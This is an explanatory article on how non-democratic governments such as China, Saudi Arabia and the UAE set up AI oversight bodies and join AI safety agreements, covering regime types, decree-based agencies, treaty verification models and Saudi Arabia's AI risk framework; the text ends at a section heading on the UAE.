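# How non-democratic governments build AI oversight institutions and join safety agreements

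## Kinds of non-democratic government, oversight bodies and verified agreements

A non-democratic government, or autocracy, is one whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. Since 2017, when the United Arab Emirates (UAE) appointed a minister for artificial intelligence (AI), several of these states have set up public bodies to develop or supervise the technology. Many have also joined international commitments on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control.

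The AI policies of non-democratic governments affect other countries, mainly because of China and the Gulf. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build some of the world's most capable models and publish many of them for anyone to download and alter. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have spare capital and energy, and are building large data centres that use imported chips. An international limit on dangerous AI would be much weaker if China stayed out. Developers who wanted to escape the rules at home might seek compute, the chips and processing capacity that AI models need, in the Gulf.

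### Who can restrain the ruler

Political scientists classify governments in two ways, which *Theories of Democratic Change Phase II* (Conroy-Krutz and Frantz, 2017) calls continuous and categorical. A continuous measure places every state on a scale from autocratic to democratic. Nord and colleagues divide such a scale into four ranges, two of them autocratic. In a closed autocracy, the executive does not face multiparty elections. In an electoral autocracy, it does, but there is too little freedom of speech and association for the vote to be fair. China, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are closed autocracies on this measure, and Kazakhstan and Russia are electoral autocracies.

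That leaves out who could stop the ruler from changing his mind, which is what a treaty partner most needs to know. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, comes much closer to answering this by sorting regimes into categories according to who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. They code a regime as dominant-party if a ruling party controls these and can at times constrain the leader, as a monarchy if a royal family controls them, and as military rule if the officer corps does. If one man and his circle hold these powers, they code the regime as personalist, whether he is a soldier or a civilian. Their coders mostly answered factual questions, such as who controls the security apparatus and whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed. A rival scheme by José Antonio Cheibub and colleagues sorts dictators into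 monarchs, soldiers and civilians. That is easier to code, but a reader learns less from it about who could overrule the dictator.

The Geddes data cover 280 regimes and stop in 2010, so placing today's governments means putting the same question to later evidence. The answers look roughly like this:

| State | Kind of autocracy | Who might restrain the ruler | Class in Nord and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
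| China | One-party state | Party leadership, doubtful under Xi Jinping | Closed |
| Vietnam | One-party state | Party leadership | Closed |
| Saudi Arabia | Ruling monarchy | Royal family, less so since 2017 | Closed |
| UAE | Ruling monarchy | Ruling families of the seven emirates | Closed |
| Kazakhstan | Presidential autocracy, close to personalist rule | No strong institution | Electoral |
| Russia | Personalist rule | No strong institution | Electoral |

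China is hard to classify. In 2018, after the Communist Party removed presidential term limits, Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright used an eight-part index of personal power to assess Xi in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman*. They judged that he was moving towards personalist rule but had not crossed the threshold. He largely controlled appointments to the party's executive committee and the security apparatus, but he had risen through the party and still governed through it. Unlike Vladimir Putin, he had no armed service loyal to him alone. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2025) went further in *A New Era of Strongman Rulers Is Upon Us*, crediting Xi with a degree of control "that Mao would have envied". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from a newspaper essay that offered no new scores. China is still a one-party state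 in that one party holds power by law, but it is much less clear whether that party could overrule its leader. Vietnam is closer to the older pattern, in which several members of a party elite govern together. Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* lists it with Cuba as the closest remaining example.

The two monarchies, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, also differ. The Saudi Basic Law lets the king name the crown prince and remove him by royal order (Constitute Project, *Saudi Arabia 1992 (rev. 2013)*). Senior princes used to be an informal check, but in November 2017 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had a number of them arrested, along with cabinet ministers. Geddes and her co-authors treat similar acts by military rulers as grounds for coding them as personalist. Dolan's *Autocracies need better adjectives; try using 'rule-compliant'* likewise finds Saudi leadership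 more personalised and the UAE's more institutional.

The evidence for Russia is fairly clear. Parliament approves what Putin proposes, and he does not rely on the main party, United Russia, as his power base, according to Brookings' *The rise of personalist rule*. The evidence for Kazakhstan is older. Center for Systemic Peace's *Kazakhstan* rates the country 1 from 1995 onwards, the lowest score on a seven-point scale of restraints on the executive, but that coding dates from the era of Nursultan Nazarbayev, who left the presidency in 2019.

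Most dictatorships contain some personal rule, which may be a reason not to treat it as a separate category. Researchers at CDDRL, a Stanford University centre, removed the category from their dataset of autocracies. Oddly, Russia and Kazakhstan, the two states in the table with multiparty elections, are the ones where institutions restrain the president least. Such elections do not bind anyone. Conroy-Krutz and Frantz note that Saddam Hussein won both of his presidential referendums with 100% of the vote.

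### Decrees and contested legislation

A decree is a binding legal act that a ruler or cabinet issues without the approval of an elected legislature. *FALQs*, Al-Khalifa's Library of Congress guide to AI rules in the Gulf, traces Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority to two decrees, a royal order of August 2019 and a cabinet resolution that December, which set out the authority's powers. Contested legislation is a statute passed by a legislature where opponents could have changed the text or voted it down. The difference matters when someone wants to change an agency, remove its head or take it to court.

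A ruler who makes law by decree can normally change it with another decree. Under Article 20 of Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers Law, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the king issues and amends both laws and treaties by royal decree after the cabinet has considered them. By contrast, a government that wants to amend a contested statute has to win the votes again in public, and may fail.

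Dismissal works the same way. King Salman appointed new chairmen of the Capital Market Authority and the government procurement authority on the same Monday, according to Ajel News' *King Salman issues royal decrees on cabinet and authority heads*. A statute can fix a head's term and list the grounds for ending it early, so a head whom the government dismisses on other grounds can go to court.

An agency created by decree can still face some lawsuits. Saudi Arabia's administrative courts hear complaints against public bodies but do not review acts of sovereignty, so a company might be able to contest a fine but probably not the order that created the agency. Bahrain's AI bill, which the upper house approved in April 2024, would go further in one respect by letting applicants appeal if the proposed AI unit refused them a licence.

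It did so unanimously, and the king appoints its members, so the vote was not contested. Outsiders can learn little from a parliamentary vote unless someone in the parliament could have said no. Democracies also use decrees. President Biden's main order on AI safety, issued in October 2023, was a decree in this sense, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

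An autocrat's decree can last longer than that. Geddes and colleagues estimate the yearly chance of a ruling monarch losing office at about 5%, excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions, and of the monarchy itself falling at about 2%. An agency in a monarchy is more at risk from the same ruler changing course than from that ruler losing power.

### Four tasks of an AI body

An AI body may promote the industry by courting investors, paying for research and training engineers. It may set rules, from binding law to non-binding advice such as the UAE's 2022 ethics guidelines and 2024 AI charter. It may test models directly, for instance to see whether they will help a user make a weapon. It may also enforce rules by issuing fines, refusing licences or ordering products off the market. A body that only tests models is an oversight institution, but one that only promotes the industry is not,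 whatever its name. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, is an example of a testing body, which began in 2023 with no power to set rules or fine anyone.

Many bodies combine these tasks. According to Al-Khalifa, the Saudi authority is responsible for developing the kingdom's potential in AI. It also writes the standards and audits organisations against its own ethical principles. Such an audit shows whether an organisation follows a set of procedures, but it may reveal very little about what a model can do. A government that monitors AI is therefore not necessarily testing models.

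Combining promotion and enforcement in one body is awkward because the officials who have to attract developers also have to punish them. Democracies have done this too. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until Congress split it up in 1974. A small state may think it has too few specialists to staff two bodies. But where a decree created the body, no outside legislature can force a split.

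### The life of an agreement

An AI safety agreement is an undertaking between states, or between a state and foreign suppliers, to limit or report AI risks. A binding one with checks goes through these stages:

1. Signature. Representatives endorse the text. With most treaties this shows an intention to join, and the main obligations do not apply yet.
2. Ratification. The state formally accepts the obligations. In the United States that takes two thirds of the senators present; in Saudi Arabia it takes a royal decree.
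3. Domestic implementation. The government turns its promise into rules that its own companies and ministries must follow.
4. Declaration. Each party formally reports what it holds or does.
5. Verification. Others gather and check evidence on compliance, meaning whether the party's behaviour matches what it undertook. They may send inspectors to a facility (on-site inspection) or watch from a distance, for example by satellite (national technical means).
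6. Response to a breach. The other parties may demand an explanation, impose sanctions or suspend their own obligations. They may also do nothing.

The word "declaration" causes some confusion here, because governments also use it in the titles of joint political statements, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Such statements are not binding, need no ratification, and usually contain nothing that inspectors could check.

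Suppose some states draw up a Training Notice Treaty. Each party must report any AI training run above a set amount of compute 30 days before it starts, and must admit inspectors who ask to see the data centre. A party may leave on six months' notice. Three states each have a developer that wants to train a very large model.

Avonia ratifies the treaty, then lets its developer train the model in secret, which is non-compliance. Brevia never ratifies, and its developer trains the model without notifying anyone. This is non-participation, and Brevia has broken no promise. Corvia ratifies but later decides to leave. It gives notice and reports as usual for six months, and its developer trains the model after that. This is lawful withdrawal, and Corvia met its obligations for as long as the treaty applied.

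The resulting models may be equally dangerous, but the remedies have little in common. Inspectors might catch Avonia, but they have no right to enter Brevia. Other states would have to reward Brevia for joining or penalize it for staying out. Drafters can slow an exit like Corvia's only in advance, through the withdrawal clause.

The distinction also affects how to interpret a state's record. A count of breaches would include only Avonia, and only if someone discovered its breach. An autocracy with no known breaches may therefore have obeyed difficult rules or avoided agreeing to any. The reason for a breach also matters. If Avonia's ministry reports a run two weeks late because it did not know what the developer was doing, Avonia has still failed to comply, but the cause is poor domestic implementation, and a competent regulator would help more than sanctions.

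### Why anyone would believe the promise

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off. Verification supports such commitments because a breach that nobody can detect brings no penalty, but detection is not enough unless someone acts on it.

Audience costs are the domestic penalty that a leader faces for breaking a public promise or failing to carry out a public threat. If a prime minister publicly signs the Training Notice Treaty and newspapers later catch her cheating, she may lose the next election. Foreign governments know this, so they have some reason to trust her signature. Frantz and colleagues argue that strongmen lack this kind of credibility because few people at home can punish them for going back on their word, which leaves them free to make deals and drop them. Frantz and colleagues name Putin and Xi, and also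 Trump, citing tariffs that he announced and then reversed. Their argument therefore depends on how much restraint a leader faces, which elections alone do not determine. Researchers have had to test this argument separately with statistics.

The audience that punishes a leader for a humiliating breach could in principle be senior party figures in a one-party state or princes in a monarchy, rather than voters. A personalist ruler has a lot to lose if he falls from power. In data from Geddes and colleagues, 69% of personalist leaders were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. But that risk gives him a reason to keep a treaty only if somebody can remove him for breaking it.

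A promise may also have to outlast the leader who made it. Dictatorships survive the fall of the dictator about half the time, but personalist ones tend to fall with their leaders, so a foreign partner has less reason to expect a successor to honour the old terms.

Other penalties for breaking a promise come from abroad and do not depend on a domestic audience. A Gulf ruler whom no voter or prince can punish may still keep a promise to guard imported chips if the supplier can refuse to ship the next batch.

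## Three views on whether autocracies can oversee AI and keep agreements

People who study autocracies disagree about how much outside pressure these governments need, and how far such pressure, like a supplier's threat to withhold chips, can make a ruler keep his promises. Some think central control makes a government better at overseeing AI. Others think nobody should rely on a ruler whom no one at home can punish. People who study arms control tend to care less about the kind of government than about what each side wants and what inspectors can see.

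Few writers hold any of these views without qualification. The work of law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, for example, provides much of the case for central control and some of the best objections to it.

### Central control makes oversight easier

Fewer people can block or delay an AI rule in an autocracy than in a democracy. A company that dislikes a draft law in Brussels or Sacramento can lobby legislators, find allies in another party or go to court, and any of these may delay the rule for years. Zhang (2024) recounts in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and finished them within three months. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the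 Thorn* describes the Chinese government as "free from the burden of compromise" and urges the United States to compete with it on regulating AI well.

The state can also give orders to developers. In April 2018 Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm had recommended content that the authorities disliked, and its owner, ByteDance, had to add human and automated checks. By February 2023 officials had told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. Zhang writes that China's wider crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022 moved much faster than American or European regulators do. A government with that much control over its companies could presumably stop a dangerous training run within hours, without a hearing.

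A ruler who expects to stay in power for decades also has more reason than an elected leader to care about the later benefits of slowing AI development, and has no voters to placate in the meantime. An elected leader who slows it faces lost jobs and investment now, while the benefits may come under a successor.

Writers on climate policy developed this argument under the name "authoritarian environmentalism", which Gilley (2012), in *Authoritarian Environmentalism and China's Response to Climate Change*, defines as making and carrying out environmental policy without public participation. Shen (2024), in *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?*, adds that a few executive agencies hold authority, policies appear quickly, and the state restricts individual freedom. Cutting emissions imposes local burdens for a benefit that the whole world shares, so firms and voters resist, and a government that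 can ignore them has an advantage. Beeson (2017), in *Coming to Terms with the Authoritarian Alternative*, takes the Chinese version seriously, noting that China has invested more in renewable energy than any other country. The scientist James Lovelock went further, suggesting that it might be necessary to put democracy "on hold for a while". Slowing a risky AI project poses much the same problem, since the developer's home country bears most of the burden while other countries also benefit from the added safety.

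*Authoritarian countries' AI advantage*, published in The Strategist in 2024, is Zhang's most direct argument that authoritarian countries have an advantage in AI. The article is about building AI, and Zhang does not extend the argument to oversight in it. Companies in China and the UAE get state contracts, public data and money from state funds, and one of Zhang's examples is Falcon, a language model from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi. One of the advantages Zhang lists is lax enforcement, which suggests a disadvantage in oversight.

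Central control would also help only if the people at the centre wanted oversight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI, has collected signs that China's leaders do. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "we must constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, speaking at Davos in 2025, compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", a large, obvious threat that people ignore. MIRI also cites Xi's agreement with President Biden, in November 2024, that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The memo supports only the claim that Chinese leaders may be willing to coordinate, and speeches are weak evidence even for that. It does not argue that central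 control makes oversight work.

One reply is that little has followed the speeches. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after the 2025 conference in Shanghai, reports that China's new AI safety institute had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. None of the Chinese companies that had signed safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though companies elsewhere had a patchy record too.

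A deeper objection comes from the environmental literature itself, where Gilley found that authoritarian environmentalism is better at producing policies than results. Shen offers a possible explanation. A central government can monitor local officials by sending inspectors, which political scientists call a police patrol, or by waiting for citizens, journalists and campaigners to complain, which they call a fire alarm. Fire alarms require few government resources, but they depend on people who are not afraid to complain. Autocracies have fewer such people, so their leaders may know less than elected leaders about what their local officials are doing.

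The remaining option is patrols, which are expensive. China's first wave of central environmental inspections penalised 29,000 companies and held 18,199 officials to account. Shen credits repeated campaigns like this with a lasting reduction in evasion, so oversight can work despite the handicap. But when local governments hired contractors to check companies' carbon data, some knowingly helped to fabricate it. *Authoritarian environmentalism 2.0* (Xiang and Lo, 2024) describes how China now combines inspection teams with emissions trading and mass mobilisation, which suggests that officials there also doubt that orders from the centre are enough.

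The same problem would arise with AI. Beijing can stop a training run in an afternoon only if it knows about the run. Zhang's law paper reports that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models by January 2024, and only about 40 of them had regulatory approval. The rules exempted models for business customers and for internal use, but a dangerous capability would probably appear first in a developer's internal systems. Even for public services, the security assessments mostly concerned control of information.

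A government that can command developers does not necessarily want to restrain them. The Chinese government makes AI policy, but it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. Zhang thinks it therefore lacks a strong commitment to strict rules. Lawyers whom Zhang interviewed said that by the end of 2023 many companies no longer needed a licence before launching a service and only had to register with a local office.

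Long-term planning looks like the weakest part of the case. Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, and *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) links the swings to how leaders saw the economy and China's technological position at the time. Shen adds that China's leadership took environmental protection seriously only after the 2012 party congress, and that a ruler who does not care about a problem gains nothing from the ability to plan for it. *Authoritarian Environmentalism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses a harsher reading, in which green policy is mainly a way to strengthen the Communist Party.

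Zhang returned to the subject in a 2025 essay, *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom*, and this time preferred the messier American system. China can impose sweeping controls with little resistance, but it can drop them just as quickly when growth falters. In the Dhaka Courier's reprint, Zhang cites the pandemic, the internet crackdown and the property slump as reminders that "with centralization comes fragility". Central control therefore seems to help a government write rules and stop projects it already knows about, but it is much less help in discovering them.

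### Nobody can hold the ruler to a promise

Even if a ruler knows what his developers are doing and wants to restrain them, a foreign government still has to judge whether he will want to next year. A group of political scientists has argued that democracies have an advantage here, because their leaders face people who can make them keep their word.

The idea of audience costs goes back to a 1994 article by James Fearon, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. Fearon modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. The audience costs of backing down grow as the public confrontation goes on, so a leader who would lose a lot by retreating can make a threat the other side believes. Fearon concluded that democracies, with their stronger audiences, should be able to signal their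 intentions more clearly.

All of this concerns threats. Applying it to a treaty means assuming that voters would punish a leader for secretly permitting a training run much as they would for publicly backing down from a threat, but most voters will not have heard of the treaty.

Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) is more relevant here because it deals with agreements. It argues that legislatures make a country's promises more credible, even though they make negotiating harder than it seems to be for dictators, who can bluff with confidence and decide without consulting anyone. Governments often need a legislature to pass laws or approve money before they can carry out an agreement. Because its debates are open, a foreign partner can see in advance who opposes a deal and how strong they are. If the legislature takes part and still approves, the partner has some reason to think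 the deal will last.

Charles Lipson argues in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that democracies have a "contracting advantage". They conduct their politics in the open, so they cannot easily deceive a partner or prepare a surprise. Lipson accepts that this openness weakens their bargaining position, but thinks it makes their promises easier to believe. His claim is about agreements between democracies, so it applies only indirectly to a treaty between a democracy and, say, China.

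Applied to AI, the argument is that a ruler who creates an oversight agency by decree can also abolish it by decree. If he breaks an international agreement, no opposition party will ask about it, no newspaper will print the leak, and no court will order the government to comply. On this view, foreign governments should therefore place less trust in his commitments from the start.

SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, finds a lack of independent oversight and enforcement of AI in the Gulf. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, the country's best-known AI company, which makes oversight harder because a regulator who criticised G42 would be criticising one of the most powerful men in the state. Several Gulf governments have also used Pegasus, a phone-hacking tool, against journalists, lawyers and activists, including Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati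 human rights defender whom the UAE later imprisoned. People like these might otherwise report a breach, and an engineer at a state-backed laboratory who was thinking of doing so would know what had happened to them. Foreign governments may not make up for the lack of domestic scrutiny. Tech Policy Press' *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* finds them less willing than before to press for political reform in the aid-dependent countries of the wider region.

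SMEX's evidence is about how governments treat their citizens, and it doesn't show that a Gulf state has broken an AI agreement. A government that spies on dissidents may still guard imported chips carefully.

Hyde and Saunders offer a more general correction in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* (2020). They argue that every government starts with some domestic constraint, usually more in a democracy, but that leaders can raise or lower it. An autocrat might, for example, announce a commitment in front of the whole party elite so that dropping it would embarrass him. Hyde and Saunders still think regime type matters, because an autocrat cannot do this as easily or safely as an elected leader. Statistical studies disagree about how large the difference is in practice.

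A ruler who faces no credible restraint at home may also accept it from abroad. Simmons et al. (2009), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, asked why more than a hundred states had joined a court that can prosecute their own leaders for atrocities. The unaccountable governments most vulnerable to prosecution joined readily, which suggests that such governments do not always avoid binding commitments. The least vulnerable states also joined readily. The states that held back were potentially vulnerable ones that already had credible ways to hold their leaders to account. Simmons et al. interpret this pattern as self-binding, in which a government that cannot make a believable promise at home gives an outside body the power to punish it. They also found that ratification was associated with tentative steps towards less violence.

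This is close to the reverse of what the sceptics would predict, and it is probably the best answer to them. But it depends on an outside body with real powers, such as a court, and none exists for AI. A ruler who wanted to bind himself would therefore have to use something like a supplier's power to withhold chips.

In *How Enemies Become Friends*, which the Council on Foreign Relations excerpted, Charles Kupchan argues that peace does not require democracy and that non-democracies can contribute reliably to international stability.

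### What each side wants and what inspectors can see

Arms control has usually had to work without trust in anyone's domestic institutions. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though limits would save them money. They think states avoid these agreements because inspectors would learn about more than compliance. The usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete in their view because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in.

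Their model has two states, A and B. In each period, A can offer B terms or act against it, for instance by attacking or by building up its own arms. B decides whether to allow inspections and whether to accept the terms. It then decides whether to invest in an attempt to arm, which may fail. A may receive a signal of any such attempt, and is more likely to if B has let inspectors in. Inspections may also improve A's prospects in a fight, since inspectors can learn where B keeps things and how well it guards them.

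A deal therefore has a lower and an upper limit on openness. Below the lower limit, A is so unlikely to detect cheating that B would rather cheat. Above the upper limit, A has learned so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call these limits the transparency requirement and the security requirement. If the lower limit is higher than the upper one, no deal is possible, even if both governments want one.

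The transparency requirement comes down to an inequality. B will refrain from secret cheating only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total gain from a deal, which is the most A could offer B as a reward for compliance. W is B's payoff once it has new arms, V is its payoff once A has punished it, and k is the cost of the attempt. δ discounts payoffs that arrive a period later. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the profit it can expect to make. Better inspection raises τ, which increases the left side.

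The λ on the left reflects Coe and Vaynman's assumption that rivals always learn when a state has succeeded in arming, because the state wants them to know so that it can bargain for better terms. This assumption may not hold for AI, since a government that had secretly trained a very capable model might prefer to use it quietly. In that case the λ drops out, and inspectors would have to be better at detecting violations to compensate.

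Surprisingly, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly A could respond. With good enough inspection, A would learn of a breach at once and respond exactly as it would have without a deal. Until then, both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Delvia could secretly train a banned AI model, and Esturia wants to make sure it does not. With no treaty, they race and get 7 points each. A treaty that both keep is worth 20 points, which they can divide as they like, for example through trade concessions. If Delvia cheats, it gets 18 points if Esturia fails to notice and 2 if Esturia catches it. At a 50% chance of detection, cheating is worth 10 points on average, so Delvia will keep the treaty only if its share is at least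 10. Delvia can also expel the inspectors and go back to racing, so it will never accept less than 7.

Esturia has to get at least as much from the treaty as it could get by racing, or by attacking with the help of what its inspectors have seen. Whether it does depends on where Delvia trains its AI, because inspectors would see few other secrets in a commercial data centre but many on a military base.

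| Access for inspectors | Chance of catching Delvia | Least that Delvia accepts | Least that Esturia accepts, commercial site | Least that Esturia accepts, military base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written records | 25% | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Visits on notice | 50% | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Visits at any time | 75% | 7 | 9 | 15 |

A treaty can work only if the minimum points Delvia and Esturia each need add up to 20 or less. At the commercial site, written records are not enough (14 + 7 = 21), but visits on notice need only 18 points and visits at any time only 16. At the military base, the totals are 21, 21 and 22, so none of the three options works. With visits on notice there, an even split leaves Esturia one point short of what it could get by attacking, but if Delvia gives up that point, it would do better by cheating. Both would prefer 10 points each to the 7 they get from racing, so both may sincerely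 want a treaty.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the arms talks between the two world wars. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the shipyards, so the treaties needed no inspectors. They never agreed to limit armies or air forces. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could have checked whether it was doing so. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because it did not want France to discover how low its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain was a democracy, so regime type alone cannot explain refusals of this kind.

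Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to limit the military use without giving up the civilian one. Aircraft factories were an early case of this problem, and AI shares it.

Negotiators can sometimes change what inspectors see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed visits to Soviet missile facilities at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty that eliminated the two sides' land-based intermediate-range missiles relied on more limited access. At a factory that also made permitted missiles, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. In the example, this moves Delvia from the last column of the table to the one before it. A neutral inspectorate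 might achieve the same by reporting only whether a state complied. But both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA reportedly infiltrated United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

Coe and Vaynman compare a state with a free press, where civilian companies run the sites that inspectors would visit, with one where the government controls the press and the army runs the sites. In the closed state, inspectors might learn about corruption, economic weakness or discontent in the army, all of which its rulers want to hide from enemies at home and abroad. Because inspections are riskier for closed states, Coe and Vaynman expect open rivals to reach agreements with each other more easily. Autocracies may therefore be harder to sign up even if they are no more likely to cheat. Better inspection technology could help with this reluctance, though not with bad faith.

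Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or a period of unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

The model also assumes that A punishes the cheating it detects. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government usually does not. To protect the negotiating process, the institute says, the government is "loath to call out and seriously act upon" breaches and keeps observing an agreement long after the other side has stopped.

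Suppose, in the example, that Esturia's inspectors find as many breaches as before but Esturia acts on only half of them. With visits at any time to the commercial site, Delvia's chance of punishment falls from 75% to 37.5%. Cheating is then worth 12 points on average, the two minimums add up to 21, and the treaty fails. It also fails with visits on notice.

Negotiations may not start at all. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can usefully discuss enforcement, and that this did not seem true when the article appeared. An analysis in War on the Rocks is more hopeful because states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, but it agrees that a shared interest in a deal may not be enough to produce one.

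### Questions on which the views part

The three views make different predictions about matters that evidence can at least partly settle.

1. Can an agency restrain the ruler who created it? People who favour central control can do without this, because they expect the agency to carry out the ruler's wishes and hope that those wishes are sound. Sceptics predict that no such agency will rule against a company close to the ruler. One well-documented ruling of that kind would count heavily against them, and a long list of fines for small companies would not.

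2. Does the agency receive true information? If Shen is right about fire alarms, officials and engineers will tell the centre what it wants to hear, and a powerful agency may still know very little. Companies in democracies hide things from regulators too, so what matters is how much more likely the truth is to come out there.

3. Why do autocracies join agreements? A government that joins to attract investment or obtain chips will probably comply for as long as the benefits last. One that joins to bind itself, as Simmons et al. think some members of the International Criminal Court did, has a reason to want penalties in the text. One that joins for prestige may do nothing further after the signing ceremony.

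4. Does inspection change what a state does? Coe and Vaynman's model implies that it should, provided that a breach has consequences. The difficulty is that states with nothing to hide are more willing to admit inspectors, so a good record among inspected states may show only that the honest ones volunteered.

5. Can inspectors examine AI without exposing secrets? A large data centre is easy to find, much as a battleship was. If it also runs systems for the army or the secret police, however, a closed state that was keeping its promises would still have good reason to turn the inspectors away.

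## AI agencies created by decree in the Gulf monarchies

An AI agency in a Gulf monarchy would find it hard to restrain the ruler who created it, because the ruling family also controls the largest AI companies there. A regulator who found a serious fault in one of those companies would have to raise it with the people who appointed them.

### Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority

King Salman created the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) by Royal Order A/471 in August 2019 and placed it under the prime minister. According to Al-Khalifa's summary, a cabinet resolution that December gave SDAIA all the powers it needs to achieve its objectives. This wording is broad but vague, and to punish a company, an agency also needs a law that defines the prohibited conduct and the penalty. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs SDAIA's board and, since 2022, has also been the prime minister to whom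 it reports.

According to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), SDAIA oversees three agencies. One writes data rules, another runs the state's data infrastructure, and the third researches and deploys AI. SDAIA therefore regulates its own staff's work. Its researchers built ALLaM, an Arabic language model that Humain, the kingdom's main AI company, later took over.

Humain is state-owned. According to King & Spalding's *From Sand to Silicon* (2026), its majority owner is the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and the oil company Aramco has a large minority stake. Mohammed bin Salman chairs the fund and became Humain's chairman when he launched it in May 2025.

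SDAIA has real penalties in one field, data protection. The Personal Data Protection Law allows fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), which can double for a repeat offence. AI in Arabia, an unsigned website, reports that SDAIA issued 48 violation decisions under its data rules in 2024 and 2025. The source is weak, but if the number is right, SDAIA does more than publish guidance. The total doesn't show whether any of the decisions went against a company close to the crown prince.

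On AI itself, SDAIA has mostly issued advice. Its main document is the national AI risk management framework, which it launched on 14 July 2026, although Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* dates publication to April. The framework covers every public and private organisation in the kingdom, but DGA Group notes that it is non-binding, and Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) describes it as a guide and a national reference. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, classifies it as a testing requirement, apparently by mistake, since Gowling WLG finds no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models in it.

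An organisation that follows the framework assesses itself. It lists the risks of its system and gives each a score from 1 to 4 for likelihood and another for impact. It then multiplies the two:

| Likelihood in a year | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium | 4, medium |
| 1–10% (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, high |
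| 10–50% (3) | 3, medium | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, high |
| 50% or more (4) | 4, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 16, catastrophic |

The framework's risk scoring works well enough for everyday problems but badly for rare disasters. In the framework's own example, a government office uses a language model to draft internal reports, and all eight risks come out as medium. A developer that estimated a 0.9% yearly chance of a threat to public safety would multiply a likelihood score of 1 by a severity score of 4 and also record a medium risk. Only a catastrophe with at least a 50% chance of happening within the year gets the top rating. Whatever the score, the organisation itself decides whether to launch the system, restrict it or stop it.

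Binding rules may follow. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* summarises a draft Responsible AI Policy that would make SDAIA the overseer of all AI systems in Saudi Arabia. SDAIA would sort systems into four risk tiers, publish a register and respond to incident reports. DGA Group adds that the draft includes audits. Public consultation ended in mid-2026. The policy would give SDAIA much more information about developers but would not change its chairman.

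### The UAE's councils and its new federal authority

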